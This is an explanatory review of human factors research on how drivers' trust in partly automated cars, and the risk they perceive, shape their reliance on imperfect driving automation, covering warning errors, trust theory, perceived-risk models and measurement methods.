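# Perceived Risk and Drivers' Reliance on Imperfect Automation

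## What do trust, reliance and risk mean in a partly automated car?

A partly automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long stretches, but it still needs a human driver to watch over it or to take over when it reaches its limits. Because the automation sometimes makes mistakes, the driver has to keep deciding how much to rely on it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, explain much of that decision by trust. They suspect that it also depends on how dangerous the drive feels. For example, a driver who happily reads messages on an empty motorway may put the phone down in fog. Researchers have not yet settled whether a feeling of risk changes how much an error reduces trust, and whether it changes how trust affects behaviour.

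Millions of people now face that decision. The penetration of such systems in China's passenger vehicles was 70.5 per cent, according to Chinese ministry figures from July 2026 reported in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Elon Musk put the number of paying customers for Tesla's version at 1.7 million in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

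### The driver's job at Level 2 and Level 3

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (the human does all the driving) to 5 (the car does all the driving, everywhere). Two of these levels matter here. At Level 2, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over immediately. The driver remains fully responsible for safe driving. One Level 2 system on sale now is Ford's BlueCruise, which costs about $50 a month and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep watching the road, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is also Level 2, despite its name.

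At Level 3 the car handles the whole driving task within set conditions. The driver may look away and watch a film, but must take back control when the car issues a request. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) point out in *How Can I Trust You?* that the driver must also notice certain failures of the vehicle itself, even without a request.

Level 3 cars have become harder to buy. Mercedes-Benz brought its Drive Pilot to the United States in 2023, but it worked only on some highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. The company then left it out of the refreshed S-Class (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). BMW has since dropped its Level 3 option from the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). The closest current example is Changan's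 Deepal SL03, which holds one of the only two Level 3 permits in China and drives itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on a few named expressways in Chongqing (IT之家, *首批 L3 级自动驾驶“证”规军，深蓝 SL03 汽车“小蓝灯”持证上岗*). This is a pilot scheme, not an ordinary sale. Ford and General Motors promise Level 3 cars for 2028.

Cars in laboratory studies often fall somewhere between Level 2 and Level 3. Ebinger and colleagues told the people in their driving simulator that they could watch YouTube while the automation drove, but that they remained responsible for safety. The level matters because looking away is allowed at Level 3, whereas a Level 2 driver who looks away is relying on the car more than the rules permit.

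### When a warning is wrong

Much of the research concerns forward collision warnings. Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested a typical one in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using 36 drivers in a simulated car with lane keeping, cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The car could not steer around a stopped vehicle. About eight seconds before reaching one, it played the message "stopped vehicle ahead", followed by "take control now" if the vehicle was in the driver's lane, or "no action needed" if it was in the other lane.

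Such a device can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | The car gives a warning | The car stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A stopped vehicle blocks the lane** | Correct warning | Miss |
| **The lane is clear** | False alarm | Correct silence |

A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that is not there, and a miss is a real hazard that the system does not detect or announce. The terms come from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, which also explains why engineers cannot just eliminate both errors. A sensor returns evidence of varying strength, and the designer has to choose how much evidence should trigger a warning. With a low threshold the car will warn about shadows and parked lorries, but with a high one it will eventually fail to warn about a real obstacle, and only a better sensor reduces both errors at once.

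False alarms and misses should weaken different habits. Alarm researchers call acting on an alarm compliance, and they use reliance in a narrow sense to mean doing nothing while the system is silent. False alarms should reduce a sensible driver's compliance because they lower the proportion of warnings that are true, while misses should reduce reliance because they make silence a less dependable sign of a clear road.

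Suppose a car passes 100 places where a stopped vehicle might be, and ten of them have one. The first version of the system warns of all ten, but also gives ten false alarms. Its warnings are right half the time (10 of 20) and its silences always (80 of 80), so the driver has good reason to doubt the warnings and no reason to look up between them. The second version never gives a false alarm but misses four of the ten vehicles. The driver should now act on every warning, but can no longer safely rely on silence. Silence is still right in 90 cases of 94, or 96 per cent, but a driver who trusted it would have run into four stopped vehicles. These percentages leave out how much harm an error does, which is one reason to consider risk as well.

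Experiments broadly support this division. Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, cite two earlier experiments, one by Wickens and colleagues on automation outside the car and one by Sanchez and colleagues on driving. In both, false alarms did more harm than misses to the main task of operating the machine, while misses did more harm to whatever else the person was doing. The effect of misses makes sense because someone who no longer trusts the alarm's silence keeps glancing up from the other task.

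A crash in China's Jiangxi province in October 2025 is an example of a miss outside the laboratory. A Changan Qiyuan A07 in assisted mode failed to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane, and the collision killed a family of three. The driver had taken both hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds, as if the lack of a warning guaranteed a clear road. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the official investigation named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the main causes.

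### Trust is an attitude, reliance is something drivers do

The driving experiments mostly use "reliance" in the wider sense it has outside alarm research, where it means leaving the automation on, watching the road less and not intervening. Trust is the driver's belief that the automation will help achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Petersen and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that affects reliance, which they describe as the actual trusting behaviour.

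Most theories connect trust and reliance in a loop. The driver sees how the automation performs, adjusts their trust, and then relies on it more or less, which affects what they see of its performance next. But trust doesn't always predict reliance. Ebinger and colleagues note that several driving studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring (how much of the time a driver watches the road) and that others found none, perhaps because other factors also affect what drivers do. One driver may trust a Level 2 car completely but watch the road because the law demands it, and another may distrust the automation but leave it on because they are tired. An experimenter therefore can't measure trust by measuring only reliance, or the reverse.

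Researchers measure trust by asking drivers about it. Ebinger and colleagues asked over the simulator's intercom eight times in each drive of about 15 minutes. Drivers rated how much they trusted the automation at that moment, from 1 (no trust) to 7 (complete trust). This method catches a sudden drop in trust within seconds of an error, but a single rating doesn't explain the drop. Petersen and colleagues waited until the end of each drive and averaged five answers, also on a seven-point scale, about the automation's competence, predictability, reliability over time, dependability and responsibility. Several of these questions come close to asking how well the automation performed. The first begins, "To what extent did the autonomy perform its function properly?" Drivers who have just sat through three false alarms ought to give a lower answer, even if they are just as willing to depend on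 the car as before.

For reliance, they watch what the driver does. Three measures recur:

- **Disengagements.** The simulator counts how often the driver switches the automation off or takes over by hand. The count is objective, but it rises with the number of occasions for taking over as well as with distrust.
- **Gaze.** Eye-tracking glasses record how the driver divides attention between the road and everything else. Zhao and colleagues considered this the most informative measure of trusting behaviour in their simulator. The figures need careful reading, since some papers report the share of time on the road and others, like Ebinger and colleagues, the share on the video. In the second case a *lower* number means more monitoring.
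- **Score on a non-driving task.** In the Michigan simulator used by both Petersen and Zhao, drivers searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among many Os and earned a point for each one they found. A driver who relies on the car should find more of them.

The last of these is the least direct, because it also depends on how quickly a person finds letters and on the penalties the experimenter sets. Petersen and colleagues took away 25 points for a collision or an emergency stop, while Zhao and colleagues planned to take away five for each emergency stop. One emergency stop would cancel the points from 25 found letters in the first design and from five in the second, so two drivers with the same trust in the car might sensibly look at the road for different amounts of time.

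### Two meanings of risk

Engineers have a settled definition of risk. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, which Ebinger and colleagues cite, defines it as a combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury that costs 100,000 dollars is then an expected loss of 100 dollars, the same as a one-in-ten chance of a 1,000-dollar dent. The standard doesn't specify multiplication, though, and many people would not regard those two prospects as equal. An engineer with good crash data could estimate this kind of risk without speaking to the driver.

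Zhao and colleagues define risk differently, as the "subjective degree of uncertainty" that goes with a situation. Their definition depends on the driver's state of mind and leaves out severity. The two definitions often agree, but not always. A car that manoeuvres erratically at walking pace in an empty car park creates a lot of uncertainty but hardly any danger. Black ice under a clear sky is very dangerous, but a driver who hasn't noticed it feels no danger. Perceived risk, the driver's own judgement of how uncertain and dangerous a situation is, combines elements of both definitions. It is also the only kind of risk that can influence a driver's decisions, because drivers don't slow down for ice they don't suspect. Experimenters, however, can directly control only the situation, so they add fog or bends and then have to find out whether the drivers perceived more risk.

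Petersen and colleagues distinguish internal risk, which comes from the automation, from external risk, which comes from the driving situation. They varied internal risk by making the collision warnings either always correct or correct only 70 per cent of the time, with false alarms at the second, third and fifth of ten encounters. They raised external risk by adding fog, which cut the distance at which a driver could see a stopped vehicle from about 1,000 feet to about 500, and the time before reaching it from 14 seconds to seven. Each driver went through all four combinations of warning accuracy and visibility.

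Other experiments combine different kinds of risk. In Ebinger and colleagues' high-risk drive, there was heavy rain with poor visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants were told that half their pay depended on driving well. The rain is an external risk and the swerves are an internal one. The pay condition is not really either, because it makes a bad outcome cost more. When drivers trust the car less in such a drive, it is hard to know which of the three changes caused it.

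Even a clean manipulation of one category can also affect the other. A bend is a feature of the road, but it also makes the automation's work harder, and drivers know that. Zhao and colleagues planned an experiment with straight roads as the low-risk condition and curvy roads as the high-risk one, and guessed that people would expect more of the automation on straight roads.

### One missed obstacle, two roads

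A driver in that simulator might be searching the touchscreen for the letter Q while a stopped vehicle blocks the lane ahead. The system does not recognise the vehicle and gives no warning, and the driver looks up just in time to brake. In one drive this happens on a straight road in good visibility, where the vehicle had been in plain view for a long while. In another it happens on a bend. The automation makes the same mistake both times, and afterwards the driver rates it from 1 to 7.

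An error might lower the driver's trust rating more on a straight road, because failing to spot a stationary car may be harder to excuse in easy conditions than on a bend. It could just as plausibly lower the rating more on a bend, where the driver has less time to recover and is more frightened, since people tend to remember what frightened them. If the rating falls by the same amount on both roads, risk has not changed the effect of the error, even if the driver trusted the car less throughout the bends.

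## Why is risk treated as part of trust?

Experimenters put fog and bends into a drive because of a common idea about trust, namely that people can trust something only if they have something to lose by it. The standard source for this idea has no cars in it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wrote about bosses, employees and colleagues. They defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, where the first party expects the second to do something important and may have no way of checking. The argument from there is short:

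1. To trust someone is to be willing to be vulnerable to what they do.
2. People are vulnerable only if they could lose something that matters to them.
3. So where people have nothing to lose, the question of trust doesn't arise.

The second premise roughly states what "vulnerable" means, so the argument depends on the first. Mayer and colleagues support it with cases that resemble trust but lack the willingness to be vulnerable. In one, an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager will punish the colleague for any double-dealing. This looks like trust, but the employee takes hardly any risk. In another, a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news. His staff can predict him perfectly, so they keep bad news to themselves. If trust were just accurate prediction, they would trust him completely.

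Risk isn't enough for trust, though. A farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain takes a serious risk, but on this account he doesn't trust the weather, because he isn't vulnerable to another party.

### A car is not a colleague

The farmer example makes the argument harder to apply to driving, because Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to a party that seems to act of its own will, and a lane-keeping system is arguably closer to the weather than to a colleague. Philosophers often make a similar distinction. A car's brakes can fail but can't betray anyone, and *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust* (Carter, 2019) sets aside trust in them, or in a climbing rope, as an impersonal use of the word.

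Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude under uncertainty and vulnerability. They dropped the requirement that the trusted party have a will, so the definition can apply to a machine. They admit that machines have no intentions, but point out that designers build automation for a purpose and that people readily credit machines with motives, especially machines that talk.

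They also describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when operators knew they were delegating to a machine. One explanation is that they felt they could share responsibility with another person but kept the final responsibility when they used a machine. A driver using Level 2 automation also keeps the final responsibility, by law.

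The argument therefore applies fairly well to machines. A driver's life and licence depend on how the car performs, and neither premise involves betrayal. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, who reviewed the foundational theories, also conclude that trust in either people or machines is necessary only when risk exists or someone perceives it. They complain that researchers keep including risk in their accounts of trust without clearly explaining its role.

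One part of the original definition fits drivers less well. Managers need trust largely because they can't watch their staff all day, but a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road constantly. A driver who watches the road, ready to brake, is much less vulnerable to the car's mistakes and doesn't need to trust it much. Drivers make themselves vulnerable by looking away, so experimenters have good reason to record where they look.

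### Four roles for risk

Mayer and colleagues complained in 1995 that nobody had settled whether risk comes before trust, is the same thing as trust, or results from it. Writers on the subject still use "risk matters to trust" for at least four different claims:

| Role of risk | The claim | On a foggy road |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Without risk there is no trust | Drivers can trust the car only if something could go wrong |
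| Cause | Risk lowers trust, or raises it | Drivers trust the car less in fog than in sunshine |
| Moderator | Risk changes the effect of one thing on another | A false alarm costs more trust in fog, or trust has more influence on where drivers look |
| Act | Taking a risk is what people do when they trust | A driver reads messages while the car drives through the fog |

The claim that risk is a condition for trust is about what the word "trust" means, so no experiment could show it to be true. The causal and moderating claims do need evidence, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from acting on it. They say that merely being willing to be vulnerable involves no risk, and that the risk begins when the person acts on that willingness. In Carter's account, by contrast, trusting someone already involves incurring some risk.

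Zhao and colleagues change the role they give risk within a single paragraph. They start from the idea that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, and infer that risk probably acts as a moderator. Their example is that a person might be more willing to be vulnerable when the risk is low. But that would make risk a cause of trust, and the premise about vulnerability doesn't establish even that, since it implies only that there must be some risk.

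In the introduction to their fog experiment, Petersen and colleagues write that lower perceived risk leads to more trust, while internal risk both reduces trust and makes it more important. External risk, they write, probably increases trust, because people who feel vulnerable look for something to depend on. They add that the influence also runs the other way, since a more trustworthy system makes a drive feel less risky. These claims could all be true together. They then ask whether risk moderates the relationship between trust and reliance, but the preliminary results they offer are average trust scores for each kind of drive. Those scores can show whether drivers trusted the car less in fog, but not whether trust had more influence on what the drivers did.

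Even researchers who claim that risk affects trust do not agree on the direction of the effect. In *Trust in Initial Encounters*, a dissertation on how trust forms early in a relationship, Johansen (2007) allows that risk may decrease trust or increase it. A hypothesis that risk "affects" trust is therefore weak unless it specifies a direction.

The most careful treatment is Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, also called *Trust in automation*. It covers 127 studies from 101 papers and sorts the findings into three layers. Dispositional trust comes from lasting traits such as age and personality, learned trust from experience of this system or similar ones, and situational trust from the circumstances of the moment. Ferronato's (2022) thesis, *The Perception of Benefits and Risks as External Variables of Situational Trust*, builds on this model and places risks and benefits in the situational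 layer. Situational factors raise or lower trust, and they also determine how much trust influences behaviour. In fog, a driver might trust the car a little less and also be guided more by the trust that remains.

Lee and See treat perceived risk as separate from trust. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is one of the attitudes, and it combines with perceived risk, workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on to form the intention to rely. On this view, a driver who turns the automation off in fog may trust it as much as before but perceive more risk. Fog can also affect trust in their model, because bad weather can make the automation perform worse, which gives drivers who notice a good reason to trust it less.

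### When trust exceeds risk

Mayer and colleagues also proposed that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in a situation, and take the risk if their trust is greater. Petersen and colleagues apply this rule to drivers and their cars.

Suppose a driver's trust in the car is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. On an empty motorway, where the driver's perceived risk is 3 on the same scale, the driver reads messages on a phone. In dense traffic, where perceived risk is 8, the driver doesn't use the phone. An experimenter who measured only phone use would wrongly conclude that traffic had lowered the driver's trust, even though it stayed at 6.

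The rule also implies that risk acts as a moderator. Let the driver's trust rise from 4 to 6 after a week without errors:

| Perceived risk | Behaviour at trust 4 | Behaviour at trust 6 | Effect of the extra trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Looks away | Looks away | None |
| 5 | Watches the road | Looks away | Large |
| 9 | Watches the road | Watches the road | None |

For this driver, extra trust matters only at a moderate level of risk. Chancey and colleagues tested a different, simpler idea, that trust guides behaviour only where there is risk. An experiment with only two levels of risk could easily miss this driver's pattern. Trust would seem to matter more on the riskier road if the levels were 2 and 5, but less if they were 5 and 9.

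The rule describes real drivers only roughly. Nobody knows how to measure trust and risk in the same units, so we can't say that a 6 on a trust questionnaire exceeds a 5 on a risk questionnaire. Reliance also varies by degree, as Lee and See acknowledge, since a driver can look away for half a second or for ten. This second problem is easier to fix, because we can treat each glance away as a separate decision, with longer glances carrying more risk. A driver with moderate trust will then take the short glances and avoid the long ones.

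A deeper problem is that the risk weighed against trust is not always the same one. For Mayer and colleagues, it is the risk of the trusting act, such as looking away in fog. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) try to reconcile the two famous definitions of trust by suggesting that people weigh the attitude described by Lee and See against perceived risk to arrive at the intention described by Mayer. Although this rule looks the same as Mayer's, their worked example uses the risk of not trusting. A crash has blocked every lane of the motorway, and a good navigation system tells the driver to take the next exit. The risk is that a driver who ignores the advice and stays on the motorway will probably arrive very late.

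So a bigger risk counts against relying on the machine in the 1995 version and in favor of it in the 2024 version. Fog makes both reading messages and driving by hand more dangerous. Unless we know which danger increases more, we can't tell from the threshold rule whether drivers will rely on the car more or less. This may be why Petersen and colleagues can cite the rule and, in the same introduction, expect fog to make people rely *more* on automation. The rule and the expectation are consistent if trust rises faster than the danger of looking away, or if drivers are thinking of the risk of managing without help.

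### Does a driver who sees no danger trust the car?

A driver on a clear, empty road may leave the automation on without considering that it could fail. The driver could still be hurt, but it sounds odd to call someone *willing* to accept a danger they haven't noticed. Mayer and colleagues cite Kee and Knox, who held that a person must be aware of the risk before a researcher can properly study their trust. They also cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who called the unreflective state confidence. Most people, for example, leave home each morning without a weapon and don't weigh the alternatives. For Luhmann, trust begins when someone sees that they could be let down and goes ahead anyway. By that standard, the driver uses the automation without trusting it.

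Luhmann's definition of trust may exclude a standard example of excessive trust in automation, the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Lee and See recount that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. If the crew suspected nothing, then in Luhmann's terms they weren't trusting the system at all, so they couldn't have trusted it too much. A definition that excludes such cases isn't much use for preventing accidents.

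The best reply distinguishes trust from the act of taking a risk. If trust is a willingness to take risks, people can have it while nothing is at stake. Whether a driver trusts the car then depends on how they would behave if they became aware of the danger. A driver who notices fog and keeps reading trusted the car all along, but one who grabs the wheel at the first bend had only been using it. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes trust ratings from easy drives harder to interpret, because both drivers might have given the car a 6 out of 7 in clear weather.

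Simulators make the difficulty worse because nobody in them can be physically harmed, so experimenters try to give drivers something else to lose. Zhao and colleagues planned to pay each participant 15 dollars plus a bonus of up to 35 dollars that depended on their score, so that a failure of the automation would have real consequences. The bonus satisfies the argument's second premise for participants who want the money, but they are still much less vulnerable than a driver at motorway speed.

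### Can risk be part of trust and also moderate it?

Even if trust involves risk by definition, it isn't circular to ask whether the amount of risk moderates the effects of trust, because the definition requires only that there be some risk. A driver who has something to lose on both a straight road and a bend can have more to lose on the bend, and an experiment can test whether that difference changes the effects of trust.

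Mayer and colleagues offer a further defence by limiting perceived risk to beliefs about gains and losses that have nothing to do with the party being trusted. Fog, traffic and the size of a penalty therefore count as risk, while doubts about the car's sensors belong to trust. Otherwise, a driver's low opinion of the car would appear on both sides of the comparison, as low trust and as high risk.

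The defence works for external risk but not for internal risk. When Petersen and colleagues make 30 per cent of the warnings false, they change what drivers are judging when they say how much they trust the car. Similarly, Stuck and colleagues report a strong negative relationship between trust and relational risk, the risk that people see in the automation itself, but some of that relationship may come from asking people nearly the same question twice.

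External risk isn't perfectly separate either, since fog, like a bend, can make driving harder for the automation. An experimenter using fog as a moderator should therefore ask drivers both how dangerous the road seemed and how well they expected the car to handle it.

### Uncertainty, severity and certain harm

Both Michigan papers define risk as a degree of uncertainty, which has strange consequences if taken literally. One common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is its variance, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the event happens. Apply it to a car that may fail to brake for an obstacle, and let each failure cost 10,000 dollars:

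| Probability of failure | Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $5,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | $9,000 |
| 1.0 | 0 | $10,000 |

The outcome is no more uncertain with a car that fails nine times in ten than with one that fails once in ten, and it isn't uncertain at all with a car that always fails. The middle column would also stay the same if each failure killed someone instead of costing 10,000 dollars.

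The vulnerability argument does not depend on this definition. Lee and See name uncertainty and vulnerability separately, and vulnerability includes the severity of the harm. Mayer and colleagues also say that the possible gains and losses affect how people interpret a risk. Still, uncertainty seems to matter in its own right. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. In another experiment they cite, people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. A driver can plan around a predictable fault, such as a car drifting to the right at the same junction every day.

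Wisniewski and colleagues note that trust is irrelevant when a machine is certain to succeed. A definition that requires uncertainty seems to make trust equally irrelevant when a machine is certain to fail, which is harder to accept. The 1995 account handles certain harm more naturally. The staff of the boss who punishes people for bringing bad news know exactly what he will do, and they don't trust him with such news because they are unwilling to be vulnerable to him.

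A defender of the uncertainty requirement can reply that a driver who is certain about one function is usually still uncertain about another. Petersen and colleagues told participants that the car could not steer around a stopped vehicle, so avoiding one did not involve trusting the steering. But participants didn't know when the next stopped vehicle would appear, so anyone busy with the touchscreen had to trust the warning.

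## What makes an automated drive feel risky, and how is that measured?

Drivers judge the risk of an automated drive largely by how many other road users there are, how close they come and whether they behave as expected. In *No Risk No Trust*, Li, Holthausen and colleagues (2019) designed nine driving scenarios to find out which features made people see risk. Participants told the levels of risk apart by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally.

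Li and colleagues separated perceived situational risk, which is the driver's judgement of external risk (the road and traffic), from perceived relational risk, which is the driver's judgement of internal risk (the automation).

A second experiment varied both the danger of the situation and what people heard beforehand about the automation's reliability. Trust was highest, and relational risk lowest, when people had heard that the system was highly reliable and when the situation was low-risk. So a less dangerous situation seems to make the automation itself look safer, which means the two risk judgements are not independent.

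### Blind crests, cyclists and pedestrians

Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in what?*, studied everyday traffic situations using a real car on a closed test course. Eighteen people rode in a Volvo that they believed was driving itself. A test driver, whom the experimenters introduced as a technician, was actually driving from the back seat. He drove each person through seven situations twice, once calmly and once aggressively. After each situation, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and explained the rating aloud. The ratings therefore measure trust, and the evidence about risk comes from the spoken explanations.

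Overtaking a moving car felt riskiest, because a crest hid the road ahead. Median trust during this manoeuvre was 5 for both driving styles. The aggressive style felt jerky, and the calm one took too long to pass. Driving style mattered more when the car passed a cyclist. The calm style began that manoeuvre earlier and left more room, and median trust was 6, compared with 5 for the aggressive style.

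Participants worried about harm to the other person when the car encountered the cyclist and a pedestrian at a crossing. One said that hitting a traffic light would matter much less than hitting a person. These passengers considered harm to strangers as well as to themselves, whereas the usual argument that trust requires vulnerability concerns what the trusting person could lose.

Meeting an oncoming car hardly troubled participants, even though both vehicles were travelling at 80 km/h and a head-on crash would have been about the worst accident possible on the course. They knew that the car could stray into the other lane but thought it very unlikely, and median trust was 6 in both styles. Their feelings seem to have depended more on the likelihood of a crash than on its severity.

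### A formula for perceived risk

He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, measured how perceived risk varied with the closeness of other vehicles. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 25 people supervised a Level 2 car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway. Another vehicle merged from a slip road into the space ahead, and the vehicle in front of it braked. Three merging gaps (5, 15 or 25 metres) and three braking rates (2, 5 or 8 metres per second squared) were combined to make nine events. A tenth event had hard braking but no merging. Each driver experienced every event twice, in random order, and after each one rated aloud how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation.

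The researchers then used stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit. The result for perceived risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, was:

perceived risk = 9.384 − 2.473 log(*gap*) − 0.201 *b* − 0.038 *y* + 0.470 *g*

Here *gap* is the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead in metres, *b* is that vehicle's acceleration (negative when it brakes), *y* is the driver's years with a licence, and *g* is a gender term that raises women's predicted ratings by about half a point. Only six of the 25 drivers were women, so the estimate of *g* is uncertain.

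The published figures fit a natural logarithm, so halving the gap adds about 1.7 points to perceived risk whatever the starting distance. Going from 20 metres to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 5. Braking at 8 rather than 2 metres per second squared adds 1.2 points, and 20 more years of driving experience subtract about 0.8.

He and colleagues conclude that relative motion with nearby vehicles accounts for most of the variation in perceived risk. This holds for ratings averaged over drivers, where their model explained 94 per cent of the differences between events. For individual ratings it explained 49 per cent, and the gap alone accounted for 40 of those 49 points. The model therefore predicts well which events drivers generally find dangerous, but leaves about half of the variation in individual ratings unexplained.

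Much the same factors affected the trust ratings. The best predictor of trust was time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. Predicted trust was 1.9 points lower when the minimum time to collision was two seconds rather than five. Perceived risk and trust had a correlation of −0.92 when ratings were averaged by event and −0.65 across individual ratings.

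Drivers rated perceived risk and trust one after the other, about the same event, and He and colleagues say they can't tell which determines the other. The automation also contributed to the danger, because it registered a merging vehicle only once the vehicle's centre had crossed the lane line. A driver who saw the gap shrink to a few metres had reason to blame both the other driver and the automation. Drivers trusted the car about 0.4 points more the second time they met an event, but repetition had no reliable effect on perceived risk in the regression.

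### Newer models follow risk from moment to moment

The regression gives one number per event. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) presents a model that also gives a running estimate, called potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD). It is based on the idea that a situation feels risky when a collision would be hard to avoid. The model finds the smallest change in the car's velocity, by braking or steering, that would avoid a collision, then accounts for how severe a crash would be. A stopped lorry should therefore feel less dangerous if a small steering movement would take the car past it. PCAD generally performed better than three earlier models on two datasets, but took longer to compute. In *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024), a dissertation that brings this work together, uncertainty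 about what neighbouring vehicles will do next also adds to the estimate.

In a later and much larger study, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed online participants short clips of 105 scripted motorway events and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each clip. They collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people and used them to reconstruct how perceived risk rose and fell within each event, assuming that every manoeuvre causes a quick rise and a slower decline. They took the shape of that response from a simulator experiment in which 25 people had rated risk continuously.

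A neural network predicted these curves from the vehicles' movements with a typical error of 0.51 points on events it hadn't been trained on. The error was 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for an older model, the driving risk field. Part of the network's advantage may come from the shape the researchers had imposed on the curves, which a flexible network can learn more easily than a model based on a fixed theory of danger can.

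The network also weighted its inputs differently as an event developed. At medium risk, signs of conflict such as closing speed made up 58 per cent of the weight while risk was rising, but 43 per cent while it was steady. Spacing and speed received more weight as risk fell. If people judge traffic the same way, a ten-metre gap feels different depending on whether it is shrinking or growing, and a formula with fixed weights can't capture that.

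*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) estimated how strongly each driver's trust, perceived risk and workload depended on their previous values. For the typical participant, perceived risk changed fastest and trust slowest. A single questionnaire at the end of a drive will therefore miss more of the changes in perceived risk than in trust.

### Asking drivers about risk

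All these models depend on ratings, which vary with when the experimenter asks for them. Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, cite an experiment by Borowsky and Oron-Gilad that used videos of hazards. People who judged a hazard as it happened gave more weight to how likely a crash was, while people who judged it afterwards gave more weight to how bad the crash would be.

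A single rating also doesn't show how long the danger lasted. In the online study, two clips had almost the same peak risk, 5.4 and 5.1. In the first, the car followed another closely throughout, and the average risk was also 5.4. In the second, the vehicle ahead braked briefly, and the average was 2.8.

Researchers often write their own questions. Perello-March and colleagues, who knew of no validated questionnaire for perceived risk in driving, used two questions about any sensation of risk or threat, one covering the whole ride and the other an accident at its end. Rachel Stuck had developed and validated scales of situational and relational risk for her doctoral thesis, but not specifically for drivers.

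Trust questionnaires are better established, but one of the most relevant includes risk in its measure of trust. Holthausen (2020) developed it in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* to measure situational trust alone. Her validation work suggested that situational trust is distinct from general trust in automation, and scores differed between a video of a near-failure and videos without one.

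*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) prints the scale's six statements in full. People rate each from 1 to 7. One statement is "The situation was risky". The others are that they trust the automation in this situation, that they would have driven better themselves, that the car performs well enough for them to do something else, that it made an unsafe judgement and that it reacted appropriately.

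Suppose a driver answers five of the six statements identically on a clear road and in fog, but rates the risk statement 2 on the clear road and 6 in the fog. If the experimenter reverses that item, so that high numbers always mean trust, and averages all six, the driver's trust score falls by two-thirds of a point even though the driver's opinion of the car hasn't changed. An experiment that uses the full scale to test whether risk lowers trust will therefore almost automatically find some effect. Experimenters can avoid this by analysing the risk item separately, or at least checking that the result holds without it.

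### Hands, brakes, pupils and hearts

Because ratings interrupt the drive and invite people to say what seems expected, researchers look for signals that need no question. He and colleagues recorded several in the merging experiment:

| Measure | Result | Does it follow rated risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a sensor on the steering wheel | Correlation of 0.98 with spoken ratings, across averaged events | Yes |
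| Braking | Seven of 25 drivers braked at least once, and reported more risk and less trust | Yes, but most drivers never braked |
| Pupil size | Correlation of 0.03 within drivers, but averaged curves matched well in the most critical merges | Only on average |
| Heart rate | Rose after events, but had no significant correlation with rated risk (0.17) | No |
| Skin conductance | Usable recordings from only two drivers | Unknown |

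The sensor's near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks because each driver was reporting the same opinion twice. Drivers pressed harder when they felt less safe, watched a row of lights show how hard they were pressing, and soon afterwards gave a spoken rating. The sensor does record when drivers feel less safe, but it also gives them another task, and some forgot to press. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) found in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* that drivers on real roads missed many events.

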